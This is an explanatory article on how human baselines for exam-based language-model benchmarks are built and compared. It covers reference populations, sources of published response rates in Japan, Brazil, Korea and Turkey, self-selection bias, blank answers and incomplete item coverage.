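# How human baselines are built for language-model benchmarks drawn from national exams

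## What a human baseline is and why national exams seem to supply one

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a model on the questions and report the share it gets right. A score of 70% may be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so many papers also report a human score for comparison, called the *human baseline*. Any claim that a model "beats humans" on a test depends on this baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, and found a human baseline in 49 of them, 47 with a numerical score.

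Many benchmarks reuse questions from national exams, such as school and university-entrance exams, professional licensing tests and civil-service recruitment tests. People have already taken these exams, sometimes in the millions, so their results seem to provide a human baseline. But someone still has to decide whose results count and find figures for the particular questions in the benchmark.

### The basic terms, with an example

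An *item* is one exam question together with its answer options or marking rule. The *proportion correct* of an item is the share of people who answered it correctly, and the remainder is its *error rate*. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) computes the proportion correct in the usual way, dividing the number of correct answers to an item by the total number of responses. It calls the result the "passing rate", which is easy to confuse with the share of candidates who pass the whole exam.

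The *reference population* is the group of people the baseline is meant to describe. The term comes from educational testing, where test publishers issue "norms", tables that summarise how a specified group scored. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, has a separate entry for "user norms". These are statistics on a group that does not represent any well-defined population, such as everyone who took a test in a certain period, or people who chose to take it. Statistics on exam candidates can easily be user norms, because people choose to apply to university or the civil service.

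Suppose 1,000 school-leavers answer four items, and a model answers the same four.

| Item | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Proportion correct | Error rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| 2 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 3 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | wrong |
| 4 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.70 | right |

The school-leavers gave 2,400 correct answers out of 4,000, an average of 60%. The model answered three of the four items correctly, so its score of 75% is 15 percentage points higher. If 1,000 applicants to a selective law school took the same items, and the proportions answering each one correctly were 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, their average would be 85%, and the model would score 10 points lower than they did. The two comparisons use the same model and items and differ only in the reference population.

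In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask for a human baseline built from a large sample of people who complete the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Exam candidates don't fit that description well, because most people who sit a university-entrance exam are still finishing school, and they have prepared for months and have a great deal at stake. They are still an acceptable reference population if the paper reporting the baseline identifies them as exam candidates instead of calling them "humans".

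### Why benchmark builders turn to exams

The first attraction of national exams is the quality of their questions. In *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia*, Koto, Aisyah and colleagues (2023) said they chose school exams because these are "meticulously designed by expert educators" and test comprehension and analysis as well as language. National exams are also originally written in the local language. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) took all 35,030 multiple-choice questions in the *KMMLU* benchmark from original Korean exams because machine translations of English benchmarks introduced typos, unnatural phrasing and questions that assume knowledge of American law.

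The second attraction of national exams is their official answer keys. A benchmark needs one undisputed right answer per item, and an exam body has already had to defend its key to candidates with a strong incentive to challenge it. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes every paper for its civil-service, licensing and technician exams as open data, keys included, and *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) turned fifteen years of them into 255,854 questions. A benchmark can still contain wrong answers if the official key is extracted incorrectly. The Taiwanese keys are visual grids whose reading order differs from the order of the questions. A slip of one cell during extraction would have given every question its neighbour's answer, an error the builders caught only by checking individual questions by hand.

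National exams have far more candidates than any research group could recruit. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, a benchmark of 8,062 questions in English and Chinese, reported that 12 million people a year take the Gaokao, China's university-entrance exam, and 1.7 million take the American SAT. They argued that exams on this scale set officially recognised standards for human ability. Son and colleagues wrote that collecting human answers themselves might have solved some problems with their baseline, but they did not have the budget. They instead used the accuracy of actual test-takers, which they could find for about 90% of the exams in their collection.

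Even when many people take an exam, the available results may not be detailed enough to show how they did on each question. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) uses teacher exams with results from more than 25,000 teachers between 2017 and 2021, but only as averages for whole exam papers. Its human baseline therefore assigns each question the average score for the exam paper it came from. Four versions of this calculation all gave a baseline near 50%. The paper calls this an estimate and says it should be treated with caution, partly because teachers take exams only in the subjects they teach, so no teacher has answered the full set of questions.

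Benchmark builders rarely use every question in an exam. Zhong and colleagues, for example, kept the multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions and removed every question that needed a human marker. A candidate's total score on the original exam therefore doesn't measure performance on the questions given to the model.

### The human figures a paper may quote

The most common baseline is the average candidate's score. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared 20 models with the average results of Brazilian students on the 2024 ENEM, the national university-entrance exam, which more than 4 million people took. All 20 models beat the students in humanities, natural sciences and languages, but the weakest model scored below them in mathematics. In the Traditional Chinese suite, test-takers averaged 68.2%, while the best model of early 2024 scored 62.1%.

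A pass mark, which testing specialists call a cut score, is the point on the scale at which the exam body starts to treat people differently. It records a decision about what is good enough, so it need not match any candidate's actual score. Koto and colleagues used passing as their standard and found that GPT-3.5, the strongest of the 24 models they tested, passed only at primary-school level.

Such figures can differ widely on a single set of exams, as the Korean benchmark shows. Son and colleagues reported an average candidate accuracy of 62.6%. They also noted that most of the licence exams in their collection require 80% to pass, and that the passing score on the Public Service Aptitude Test, a screening exam for Korean civil servants, had averaged 83.7% over five years. They therefore took 80% as the minimum for a human expert and expected the best experts to score close to 100%. A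 model that scored 70% on these questions would beat the average candidate, fail most of the licence exams and trail the best experts by nearly 30 points. The average also combines candidates with very different levels of experience. Of the 243,777 questions kept after cleaning, about a quarter come from exams with no entry requirement, while about 40% come from exams that require four or more years of work experience. Son and colleagues warned against comparing human accuracies directly for this reason.

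Whether a model appears to match humans depends on which candidates it is compared with. Zhong and colleagues gave two human scores for each task in their benchmark, one for the average test-taker and one for the top 1% (the top 10% for the Chinese lawyers' exam). Across all tasks, these were 67 and 91. On reading comprehension from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, GPT-4 scored 85.9 without worked examples in its prompt, compared with 56 for the average candidate and 91 for the top 1%. The same result can therefore be used to claim that GPT-4 beats humans or that it has not caught up with them. The human scores are also rougher than they look, because for the LSAT, the SAT and several other exams, Zhong and colleagues rescaled candidates' total scores to a maximum of 100. As a result, all three LSAT sections have the same human scores, 56 and 91.

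Percentiles can also replace the comparison of accuracies. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms, so that a system above the median matches at least half of the people and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the single best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A comparison with the average doesn't show how many people outscored the system. In the four-item example, if everyone who solved a harder item also solved the easier ones, then 300 of the 1,000 school-leavers got all four right, 200 got three, 200 got two, 200 got one and 100 got none. The model with three right is 15 points above the human average, but 30% of the humans outscored it.

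The remaining two figures, the paid panel's score and the expert estimate, both come from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which set the pattern for exam-style benchmarks. The paper introduced MMLU, a collection of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for graduate-school and medical licensing exams. Unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 34.5% correctly. The paper estimates expert accuracy at approximately 89.8%.

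The workers' measured accuracy was 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from blind guessing on questions with four options. If workers either knew an answer or guessed at random, 34.5% correct corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers, since 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.345.

The 89.8% is an estimate; no group of experts sat the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up the accuracy of real test-takers at the 95th percentile for the exams behind their questions. For the US Medical Licensing Examination this was around 87%, which they used for the professional medicine questions. Where they could find no such figure, they made "an educated guess". An estimate that includes guesses is too rough to justify a decimal place. It also assumes that accuracy on real exams carries over to practice questions, and it describes someone near the top of medicine, law and every other subject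 at once, though no such person exists. It is reasonable enough as a rough ceiling for specialists each working in their own field.

The largest and strongest GPT-3 model in 2020 scored 43.9% on the test, 9 percentage points above the paid workers and 46 below the expert estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with the experts and concluded that models needed to improve substantially in all 57 subjects. A less careful comparison, using only the paid workers, would have suggested that GPT-3 had surpassed people.

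Reporting standards have begun to require the details readers need to tell these figures apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, requires reports with a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions under which they worked. If the human statistic is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's score, the report must justify the choice.

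### KoGEM, a benchmark with two kinds of human data

The human baseline for KoGEM, a test of Korean grammar, combines published exam statistics with results from a paid panel, and both are documented well enough to follow step by step. In *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,524 multiple-choice items from four sources, covering pronunciation, word formation, sentence structure, meaning and the official norms of spelling and usage. They chose exams written for native speakers and left out questions that depend mainly on images.

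| Exam | Purpose | Years | Items | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) | university entrance | 1994–2023 | 70 | published rates |
| National United Achievement Test (NUAT) | mock exams for the CSAT | 2006–2024 | 861 | published rates |
| High School Qualification Exam (HSQE) | high-school equivalency | 2001–2024 | 178 | crowd panel |
| Civil Service Exam (CSE) | recruitment of national and local officials | 2006–2023 | 415 | crowd panel |

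The CSAT, the famous exam in this list, supplies under 5% of the items. More than half come from the NUAT, which high-school students in all three years take several times a year as practice. The civil-service items come from recruitment exams at two levels, the 9th grade and the harder 7th grade.

For the CSAT and the NUAT, Kim and colleagues found *published response rates*, the proportions of correct answers that an outside organisation had released for individual items. They found none for the other two exams, so they paid a *crowd panel*, people recruited through an online research company, to answer the questions. According to the table, published rates cover 931 items, or 61% of the benchmark, and the panel covers 593. The paper's description of the panel gives 583 items, but 593 fits better with the 21.95% that Kim and colleagues report for random guessing, because a one-in-five chance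 on 931 items and a one-in-four chance on 593 gives that figure.

The human average for KoGEM therefore combines the scores of teenagers who took mock papers and the entrance exam itself with those of paid volunteers, who answered questions from exams that other people had taken to earn a school qualification or a government job.

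## Where published response rates come from and whom they describe

Whoever records the answers behind a published response rate also determines, often unintentionally, which people the rate describes. In Japan, the education ministry tests an entire year group. Korean candidates type their answers into a scoring website after the exam, and a Turkish revision platform logs its users' answers.

| Who records the answers | Example | People in the figure | People left out |
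|---|---|---|---|
| A government that tests everyone | National Assessment of Academic Ability, Japan | Nearly all pupils in a school year | Absent pupils, schools that don't take part |
| An exam body that releases individual records | ENEM, Brazil | Everyone who sat the exam | People who never applied or stayed away |
| An organisation that tests a sample | NAEP, United States; TIMSS, international | Pupils drawn at random | Pupils whom the rules exclude, pupils who refuse |
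| A scoring service | EBSi and Megastudy, South Korea | Candidates who submit their answers | Candidates who don't |
| A learning platform | EBA, Turkey | Users who practise there | Everyone who practises elsewhere or not at all |

### A whole school year in Japan

Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability comes closest to a complete count. The education ministry has run it since 2007, normally every year, for all pupils in grades 6 and 9, the last years of elementary and middle school. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) turned the 2022 grade 9 tests into a 44-item benchmark. The answers of 928,509 pupils give human averages of 49.7% in science, 52.0% in mathematics and 69.3% in Japanese.

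Schools give this test to their pupils, so the Japanese figures include 15-year-olds who have given up on mathematics. These pupils would be missing from most exam statistics, because a university-entrance exam leaves out everyone who doesn't apply. Even a census misses pupils who are absent on the day and schools that don't take part. The averages also describe only one age group in one country. The ministry uses the results to guide policy and teaching, so a pupil has less reason to keep working on a hard question than someone competing for a university place.

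For each item, the official reports list the kinds of answer that pupils gave, the percentage who gave each kind, and whether it counted as correct. In one mathematics item, pupils had to show that two even numbers that differ by 4 always add up to a multiple of 4. If the smaller number is 2n, the sum is 2n + (2n + 4) = 4n + 4 = 4(n + 1), which is a multiple of 4 because n + 1 is a whole number. According to the report, 20.0% of pupils reached 4(n + 1) and explained it fully, while 2.0% stopped at 4n + 4 and gave a valid explanation from there. Another 19.4% gave an answer that fitted none of the listed types, and 19.6% wrote nothing.

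A breakdown like this lets researchers check whether a model makes the same mistakes as pupils, such as adding 2n and 2n + 4 to get 8n. They couldn't do this with only the proportion of correct answers. But the tables total the answers to each item separately, so they don't show whether the pupils who left this item blank also failed the others. Checking that would require a record for each pupil, which Takami and colleagues suggest future work could use where the government's data-lending programme permits it.

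### Individual records in Brazil

INEP, the Brazilian government institute responsible for the ENEM university-entrance exam, publishes an anonymised file each year with every test-taker's answers and grades. The file also includes their age, gender, race, type of school and replies to a questionnaire about their family's circumstances.

Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, used the 2022 file to test whether models answer like any particular group of Brazilians. INEP prints the exam in several colour-coded versions, which contain mostly the same questions in different orders. Each question has its own identifier, so the researchers could match it across versions, pool the answers and calculate the share of people who chose each of the five options. They repeated the calculation for eight socioeconomic levels, using an index built from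 information such as parents' education and family wealth. Average accuracy rose from 47% at the lowest level to 77% at the highest.

Individual records let a researcher choose the reference population instead of accepting the one behind a published figure. The same file can yield a baseline for all candidates, for those from public schools or for those of a certain age. The researcher can also decide how to treat unanswered questions. This takes some care because ENEM runs over two days and some people attend only one. If someone missed the mathematics paper, its 45 questions shouldn't be counted as wrong answers.

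ENEM is voluntary, and people take it mainly because many universities require it, so even a complete set of records describes only Brazilians who want to enter higher education. Five of the 45 questions in the languages section depend on whether the candidate chose English or Spanish, so the response rates for the English questions come only from people who chose English.

### Random samples of pupils

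The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to estimate how the whole population performs. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, does the same in dozens of countries, drawing schools at random and then whole classes within them. In both assessments, each pupil receives a booklet containing only part of the question pool, so the organisers can cover a broad curriculum without giving anyone a very long test. If a country tests 4,000 pupils and each question appears in a seventh of the booklets, about 570 pupils answer any given question.

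Such a sample usually needs weights, because organisers often test extra pupils from small groups to report on them separately. Suppose that 90,000 pupils attend schools in towns and 10,000 attend schools in villages, and that an assessment tests 500 of each. On one item, 70% of the town sample and 40% of the village sample answer correctly. The plain average of the 1,000 answers is 55%. Weighting each answer by the number of pupils it represents gives 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. A benchmark builder who downloaded the raw answers and ignored the weights would understate human accuracy on this item by 12 points.

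Pupils don't choose whether to be in a random sample, so 570 answers collected this way can describe a country's pupils better than 100,000 from volunteers. The main weakness is that pupils have little reason to try hard, because they get no personal result from NAEP or TIMSS. The rates therefore probably understate what they could do if a university place depended on it.

### Scoring services in South Korea

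Candidates for the Korean CSAT want to know how they did before the official results arrive, because universities may set a minimum CSAT standard for early admission and a cutoff score decides regular admission. They can enter the answers they remember or noted down into a scoring service, which marks them and estimates a grade. The service also uses all its users' entries to calculate the proportion who answered each item correctly. EBSi, the learning platform of the public educational broadcaster EBS, and Megastudy, a private education company, both publish these proportions.

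Two benchmark papers give conflicting accounts of who recorded their CSAT figures, although the same two researchers worked on both. *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (Park and Kim, 2025) introduced KoNET, a set of Korean exam questions presented to models as images, with human error rates for 327 of the CSAT items. Park and Kim attributed the rates to official statistics from KICE, the state institute that sets the CSAT, and said they were based on about 505,000 students.

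Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, followed with a benchmark of CSAT mathematics from 2014 to 2025 and again described its error rates as official. In the appendix, they write that the rates come from EBSi, which collects answers from "a large share of the actual test takers" right after the exam and publishes the results. They call these rates official because EBSi's statistics are the standard reference for item difficulty in Korea. They add that KICE publishes score distributions but, as a matter of policy, no figures for individual items. However, their discussion of earlier research states that KICE does release statistics for each item.

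The appendix is the most believable of these accounts because it explains how the data came about and why KICE isn't the source, while the other passages only name KICE as the source. The gaps in the data also suggest that the rates came from somewhere else. KICE has every answer sheet and could easily calculate a rate for every item, yet both papers found rates mainly for harder questions or those worth more points.

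The 505,000 figure can't be the number of answers behind each rate, because KoNET covers 41 CSAT subjects, including chemistry, economics and Arabic, and each candidate takes only a few. Park and Kim most likely reported the total number of exam candidates alongside rates that EBSi had calculated from its users' entries.

If so, KoNET's human figures describe volunteers, and a reader who assumes they cover all candidates will trust them too much. Park and colleagues write in their abstract of "nationwide cohorts of hundreds of thousands of examinees", which may well be accurate if EBSi's users make up a large enough share of candidates. But their appendix doesn't give that share or mention any weighting to correct for differences between EBSi's users and other candidates.

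KoGEM, the Korean grammar benchmark, takes its response rates for the CSAT and its practice exam, the NUAT, from the other service, Megastudy. Megastudy has published the accuracy for each question since 2016, but KoGEM's exam papers go back to 1994. Kim and colleagues report at least 10,000 responses per question, or about 2% of the candidates in an exam taken by roughly half a million people. These respondents chose to check their answers with a company that sells exam preparation.

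Comparing the two services' rates for the same items would take little work. Large differences would prove that at least one group of users is unrepresentative. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that both groups are representative, because both services miss the candidates who never check their answers.

Even a complete count of CSAT candidates would not describe Korean school-leavers. According to Financial News' *196,000 Repeat Test-Takers Take This Year's CSAT... Highest in 23 Years* (2026), about 196,000 people no longer at school, including graduates trying again and holders of an equivalency certificate, applied for that year's exam. That is more than a third of a typical year's candidates. Many of them have had at least an extra year to prepare.

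The NUAT has a different population because it is for pupils still at school. *전국연합학력평가와 수능 모의평가의 이질성이 학교 교육에 미치는 영향* (양, 2017) compares the mock exams that Korean pupils take in their final year. Regional education offices run four of these, the NUATs, and KICE runs two, which graduates can also take. The study describes the two kinds of exam as quite different despite their similarities. It tracked how the mathematics results of 161 pupils at two Seoul high schools changed as the group of test-takers changed.

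An item would therefore probably have a higher proportion of correct answers in the CSAT than in the NUAT, even if pupils at school found it equally hard in both exams. Most of KoGEM's published rates are for NUAT items, so they mainly describe pupils who use Megastudy, and only a small part comes from the older and more practised CSAT population.

### Practice platforms and unnamed sources

*TurkishMMLU* (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) takes its human figures from a study website, not from an exam. Its 10,032 multiple-choice questions come from EBA, a site where the Turkish education ministry offers free material to high-school students preparing for the university-entrance exam. Users pick a school grade and a subject, and receive tests of ten questions. After finishing a test, they can see the right answers and watch video solutions. Beside each question, the site shows a "correctness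 ratio", the percentage of users' responses that were correct.

These ratios are low. When Yüksel and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, the hardest 30% had ratios up to about 28%, and the easiest 30% had ratios of about 41% or more. Each question has five options, so blind guessing would give 20%. With the same allowance for guessing as for the MMLU workers, 28% corresponds to knowing 10% of the answers, and 41% to knowing about 26%.

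Students preparing seriously for a national exam probably know more than these ratios indicate. The site's design suggests other explanations for the low ratios. A user can try a topic before studying it, or click through ten questions quickly to reach the videos. If the site counts skipped questions as wrong, that would lower the ratios further. Yüksel and colleagues accurately describe the ratio as the actual performance of students, but these students were practising, with nothing at stake and nobody checking whether they used a textbook. The ratios are more useful for ranking questions by difficulty, which is how the paper uses them, than for measuring what Turkish students can do.

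The origin of the Taiwanese human average of 68.2%, given in the previous section, is harder to establish. For *TMMLU+*, Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024) gathered questions from 962 exams held between 1998 and 2023, ranging from junior high-school tests to professional certificates, and added some from earlier benchmarks. They obtained human answers for 44 of their 66 subjects. They describe the respondents as exam takers, but their explanation of the human baseline does not identify the organisation that recorded the answers or give the number of respondents.

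An exam body could calculate the proportion of correct answers from answer sheets, and a practice website could do so from its logs, so the method of calculation doesn't show where the 68.2% figure came from. Until someone identifies the source, it's safer to read it as the average accuracy of people who may have answered these questions in an exam room or at home. It's clearer whom the KMMLU average of 62.6% describes, because Son and colleagues call it the accuracy of people who took the exams.

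The gap between 68% in Taiwan and a typical ratio between 28% and 41% in Turkey is very weak evidence about the students in either place, because the questions differ and the conditions under which people answered them may differ too.

### What pushes a rate up or down

Repeated attempts matter most on practice platforms. Suppose 100 users try a question and 30 get it right. Later, 50 of the other 70 read the solution and try again, and 40 of them succeed. If the site counted every attempt, it would show 70 correct responses out of 150, or 47%. Only 30% of the users got the question right on their first attempt, which is the figure to compare with a model seeing the question for the first time. Counting every response also gives more weight to people who practise a lot. An exam sitting avoids both problems because each candidate answers each question once.

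Blank answers affect response rates from every kind of source, and the effect depends on how the recorder treats them. For example, on a five-option item given to 1,000 candidates, 560 might answer correctly, 240 might answer wrongly and 200 might leave it blank.

| Treatment of the 200 blanks | Calculation | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| Leave them out | 560 / 800 | 70% |
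| Treat them as random guesses | (560 + 40) / 1,000 | 60% |

None of these is right for every purpose. The first measures what candidates achieved on the day, the second describes only those who tried, and the third estimates what would have happened if everyone had been made to choose an option. The choice can visibly change the result. In the Japanese item about even numbers, 20.0% of all pupils reached 4(n + 1) with a full explanation, compared with 24.9% of the pupils who wrote something (80.4% of the total). Testing specialists also distinguish a blank in the middle of a paper from a run of blanks at the end, which suggests that the candidate ran out of time.

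Models are rarely allowed to leave a question blank. Takami and colleagues told theirs that they had to answer, and added a stricter instruction for GPT-5 after it sometimes returned nothing in trial runs. The Japanese pupils could skip questions. This difference favours the models on multiple-choice tests, where guesses earn some marks by chance. The advantage mostly disappears on items that ask for a written proof, because a guess there earns almost nothing.

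Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, a rule known as negative marking, which gives candidates a reason to leave questions blank. Until 2016 the American SAT gave 1 point for a correct answer and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess therefore had an expected gain of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. Cautious candidates left blank the questions they would have had to guess, which lowered the proportion correct compared with an exam where wrong answers carry no penalty.

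Negative marking creates a second problem when inferring the share of correct answers from scores. In the example above, 560 right answers and 240 wrong ones would earn 560 − 60 = 500 points out of 1,000. Dividing the points by the maximum gives 50%, although 56% of the candidates answered correctly. If a model is scored on the same questions without deductions, its accuracy should be compared with the 56%.

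Elective subjects change who answers each item, so items with the same correct-response rate can differ in difficulty. Suppose 60% of calculus candidates solve a calculus item and 60% of statistics candidates solve a statistics item. If the calculus candidates are better at mathematics overall, the statistics item may be much easier, and the two rates would differ if both groups took both papers.

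Han's *Increase in Top Grade Share for Math 'Hwaktong'* reported preliminary figures from Etoos, a private education company, on the CSAT for 2022 entry. Among candidates expected to reach the top grade in mathematics, 69.9% had taken calculus, 21.3% probability and statistics, and 8.7% geometry. The response rates for geometry items and for probability and statistics items therefore leave out most of these candidates. The shares don't prove that calculus candidates were stronger on average, because they depend partly on how many people chose each elective.

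The candidates taking each subject also change from year to year. Financial News described candidates increasingly moving to social studies and to probability and statistics, which would change the rates in those subjects even if the questions stayed equally hard. Since the CSAT for 2022 entry, grammar questions have been part of an elective called Language and Media, so the rates for KoGEM's newest CSAT items come from candidates who chose to be examined on grammar. When a benchmark such as KoNET combines rates from many electives, the average describes a hypothetical candidate who takes every subject and is as well prepared in each as the people who chose it.

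Self-selection is hardest to correct because measuring its effect requires data from the candidates who are missing. Let *r* be the share of candidates who submit their answers to a scoring service, *p*₁ the proportion correct among them and *p*₂ the proportion correct among the rest. The true rate for all candidates is *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₂. The service publishes *p*₁, which differs from the true rate by (1 − *r*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂). The error therefore grows with the share of candidates missing and with the difference in proportion correct between the two groups.

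Suppose 200,000 of 500,000 candidates use the service, so *r* is 0.4, and 65% of them solve an item that only 50% of the others solve. The true rate is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56%, but the service reports 65%, which is 9 points too high. A model with 60% accuracy on such items would appear to do worse than humans even though it did better than the average candidate.

For the Korean services, the error probably runs in this direction. Candidates whose applications depend on their CSAT score have more reason to check it than those who gave up halfway through the paper. The error could run the other way if confident candidates don't bother to check. The bias also varies between items. Almost everyone solves the easiest items, so users and non-users can't differ much on those, but they can differ widely on items of medium difficulty.

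If an exam body publishes the average raw score, anyone can test a scoring service for this bias. Each item's points multiplied by its proportion correct, summed over all items, equals the average score of the people whose answers produced the rates. For three items worth 2, 3 and 4 points, with rates of 90%, 60% and 40%, the average is 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 5.2 points. An official average of 4.5 would show that the service's users did better than candidates in general. The test doesn't work for CSAT mathematics, because EBSi releases no rates for the 2-point items and KICE reports scores on a standardised scale.

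Collecting more responses of the same kind doesn't reduce the 9-point bias, which shrinks only if the service reaches a larger share of the candidates or its users become more like the rest. With 200,000 responses, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate from a random sample and the true value) would be about 0.1 percentage points, so the published 65% would look extremely precise despite the bias. A random sample of 30 candidates would have a standard error of about 9 points, so its estimate would typically be about as close to the true value as the estimate from 200,000 volunteers.

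## Matching the human figure to what the model is asked

A published rate can be the wrong figure to compare with a model's score even if it describes its population perfectly. The people may have answered different questions, seen the same questions in a different form, or had their answers marked by a different rule. Any of these differences can be large enough to reverse the result.

### Items without a released rate

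A benchmark's *coverage* is the share of its items that have a human figure. KoNET contains 2,377 questions from four Korean exams: the CSAT and three equivalency tests for people who didn't finish elementary, middle or high school. Only the CSAT part has human error rates, and they cover 327 of its 897 items, or 36%. Park and Kim found these rates mainly for harder items, and they range from 10.6% to 98.2%.

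KCSAT-ML has rates for 339 of its 664 mathematics items (51%). Mathematics items on the CSAT are worth 2, 3 or 4 points, with harder items generally worth more, and the share of items with rates rises steeply with point value.

| Points | Items | Items with a human rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 313 | 76 | 24% |
| 4 | 283 | 263 | 93% |

The 2-point items have no rates because EBSi doesn't release them, but Park and colleagues don't explain why three quarters of the 3-point items lack them too. A likely reason is that candidates and newspapers mostly want to know about the hardest questions. After about 91,000 people used EBSi to score a June mock exam, Asia Business Daily's *Most Korean Language Questions with High Error Rates Linked to EBS* focused on the questions most of them got wrong. Such a list helps students decide what to revise, but it is a poor basis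 for a human average because it leaves out the questions that nearly everyone answered correctly.

Suppose an exam has 30 items and a scoring service releases candidates' correct-answer rates only for the harder 15. Candidates average 35% on those and 85% on the other 15, so they average 60% on the whole exam. A model that scores 55% on all 30 items is 5 points behind them, but it appears to lead by 20 points if a paper compares its score with the 35% average from the released items.

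Both Korean papers avoid this mistake. Park and Kim compare models with candidates only on the 327 items that have rates, and Park and colleagues use only their 339 items in every analysis that involves difficulty. A reader who combines figures from different parts of a paper is more likely to make it. In Park and Kim's main results, for example, GPT-4o scores 66.1% on all 897 CSAT items, but readers cannot calculate a human average for that set from the released rates.

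Scoring the model only on the shared items, as both papers do, makes the comparison fair but changes what it measures. In the table below, two invented models have the same overall score on the 30-item exam.

| | 15 items with rates | 15 items without rates | All 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 35% | 85% (unpublished) | 60% |
| Model A | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Model B | 45% | 65% | 55% |

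Both models trail the candidates by 5 points on the whole exam. On the shared items, Model A still trails by 5, but Model B leads by 10. Real models can behave like Model B because they don't always do badly on the same items as people. Park and Kim found a weaker correlation between the error rates of models and candidates than they had expected. A paper that scores only the shared items should therefore limit its claim to those items, which in the Korean case are mostly the harder ones.

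The alternative is to keep all the items and calculate the lowest and highest human averages that the missing rates would allow. In the 30-item example, the average would be 17.5% if nobody had solved any of the items without a rate, and 67.5% if everyone had solved all of them. A model that scored 70% would therefore beat the human average whatever the missing rates were, but a model that scored 55% might or might not. The gap between the two bounds equals the share of items without a rate. It is 50 percentage points in the example, and would be 49 for KCSAT-ML and 64 for the CSAT part of KoNET.

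Knowing how the service chose which items to publish can narrow the range. If it published the 15 hardest items, and 50% of candidates solved the easiest of these, then at least 50% must have solved each unpublished item. The lower bound rises to 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 50% = 42.5%. This reasoning fails if the service skipped some hard items, so a benchmark builder needs to know the rule for publication. The Korean papers don't give a rule that accounts for all the gaps.

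Bounds also help when a paper groups its human rates instead of averaging them. Park and colleagues sort their 339 items by the candidates' error rate, with 148 items at up to 50%, 113 at 51% to 75%, and 78 at 76% or more. Candidates would average about 66% correct if every item were at the easy end of its group, and about 30% if every item were at the hard end. GPT-5.1 scored 93.2% on these items when it was free to reason at length, so it beat the average candidate wherever the true average falls in that range.

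### Human scores that include other questions

A human score for a whole exam can include questions that the benchmark left out. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 19,000 closed questions, in which candidates choose from given answers. They come from the archives of Poland's Central Examination Board, which sets school exams and professional exams in fields such as forestry and mining. The paper shows the results of candidates and models side by side, averaged over 2015 to 2023.

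| Exam | Figure for candidates | What it measures | Mistral Large, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school, mathematics | 47.8% | Average exam score | 43.6% |
| High school, mathematics | 32.4% | Average exam score | 43.8% |
| High school, biology | 35.7% | Average exam score | 77.2% |
| Professional exams | 82.5% | Share of candidates who passed | 62.9% |

The model and the candidates were scored on different sets of questions, so the model's apparent 41-point lead over biology students and 20-point deficit against professional candidates are not direct comparisons. Jassem and colleagues acknowledge that the school averages include open questions, for which candidates write their own answers, and that the model was not given these. They also removed closed questions that depend on pictures or charts, but the candidates' scores still include them.

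Open questions can easily create a lead of this kind. Suppose an exam awards 20 points for closed questions and 40 for open ones. The average candidate earns 12 points on the closed questions and 10 on the open ones, for a total of 22 out of 60, or 37%. A model tested only on the closed questions that gets 55% of them right seems to lead by 18 percentage points, although candidates scored 60% on those questions.

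This may have happened in biology, where candidates' average score fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the average of the same four models rose from 48% to 77%. Jassem and colleagues suggest that the open questions may have become harder. If so, the closed questions could have become easier for candidates as well as for the models, and the candidates' falling average would not show it.

The human figure for professional exams is a pass rate: 82.5% of candidates reached the pass mark of 50%. Average accuracy can't be estimated well from a pass rate. The average would be 41% if everyone who passed had scored exactly 50% and everyone else zero, and 91% if everyone who passed had a perfect score and everyone else just missed the pass mark. The model's 62.9% is above the pass mark, so a candidate with that score would have passed. It would be fairer to compare the share of exam papers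 on which the model reaches 50% with the share of candidates who passed.

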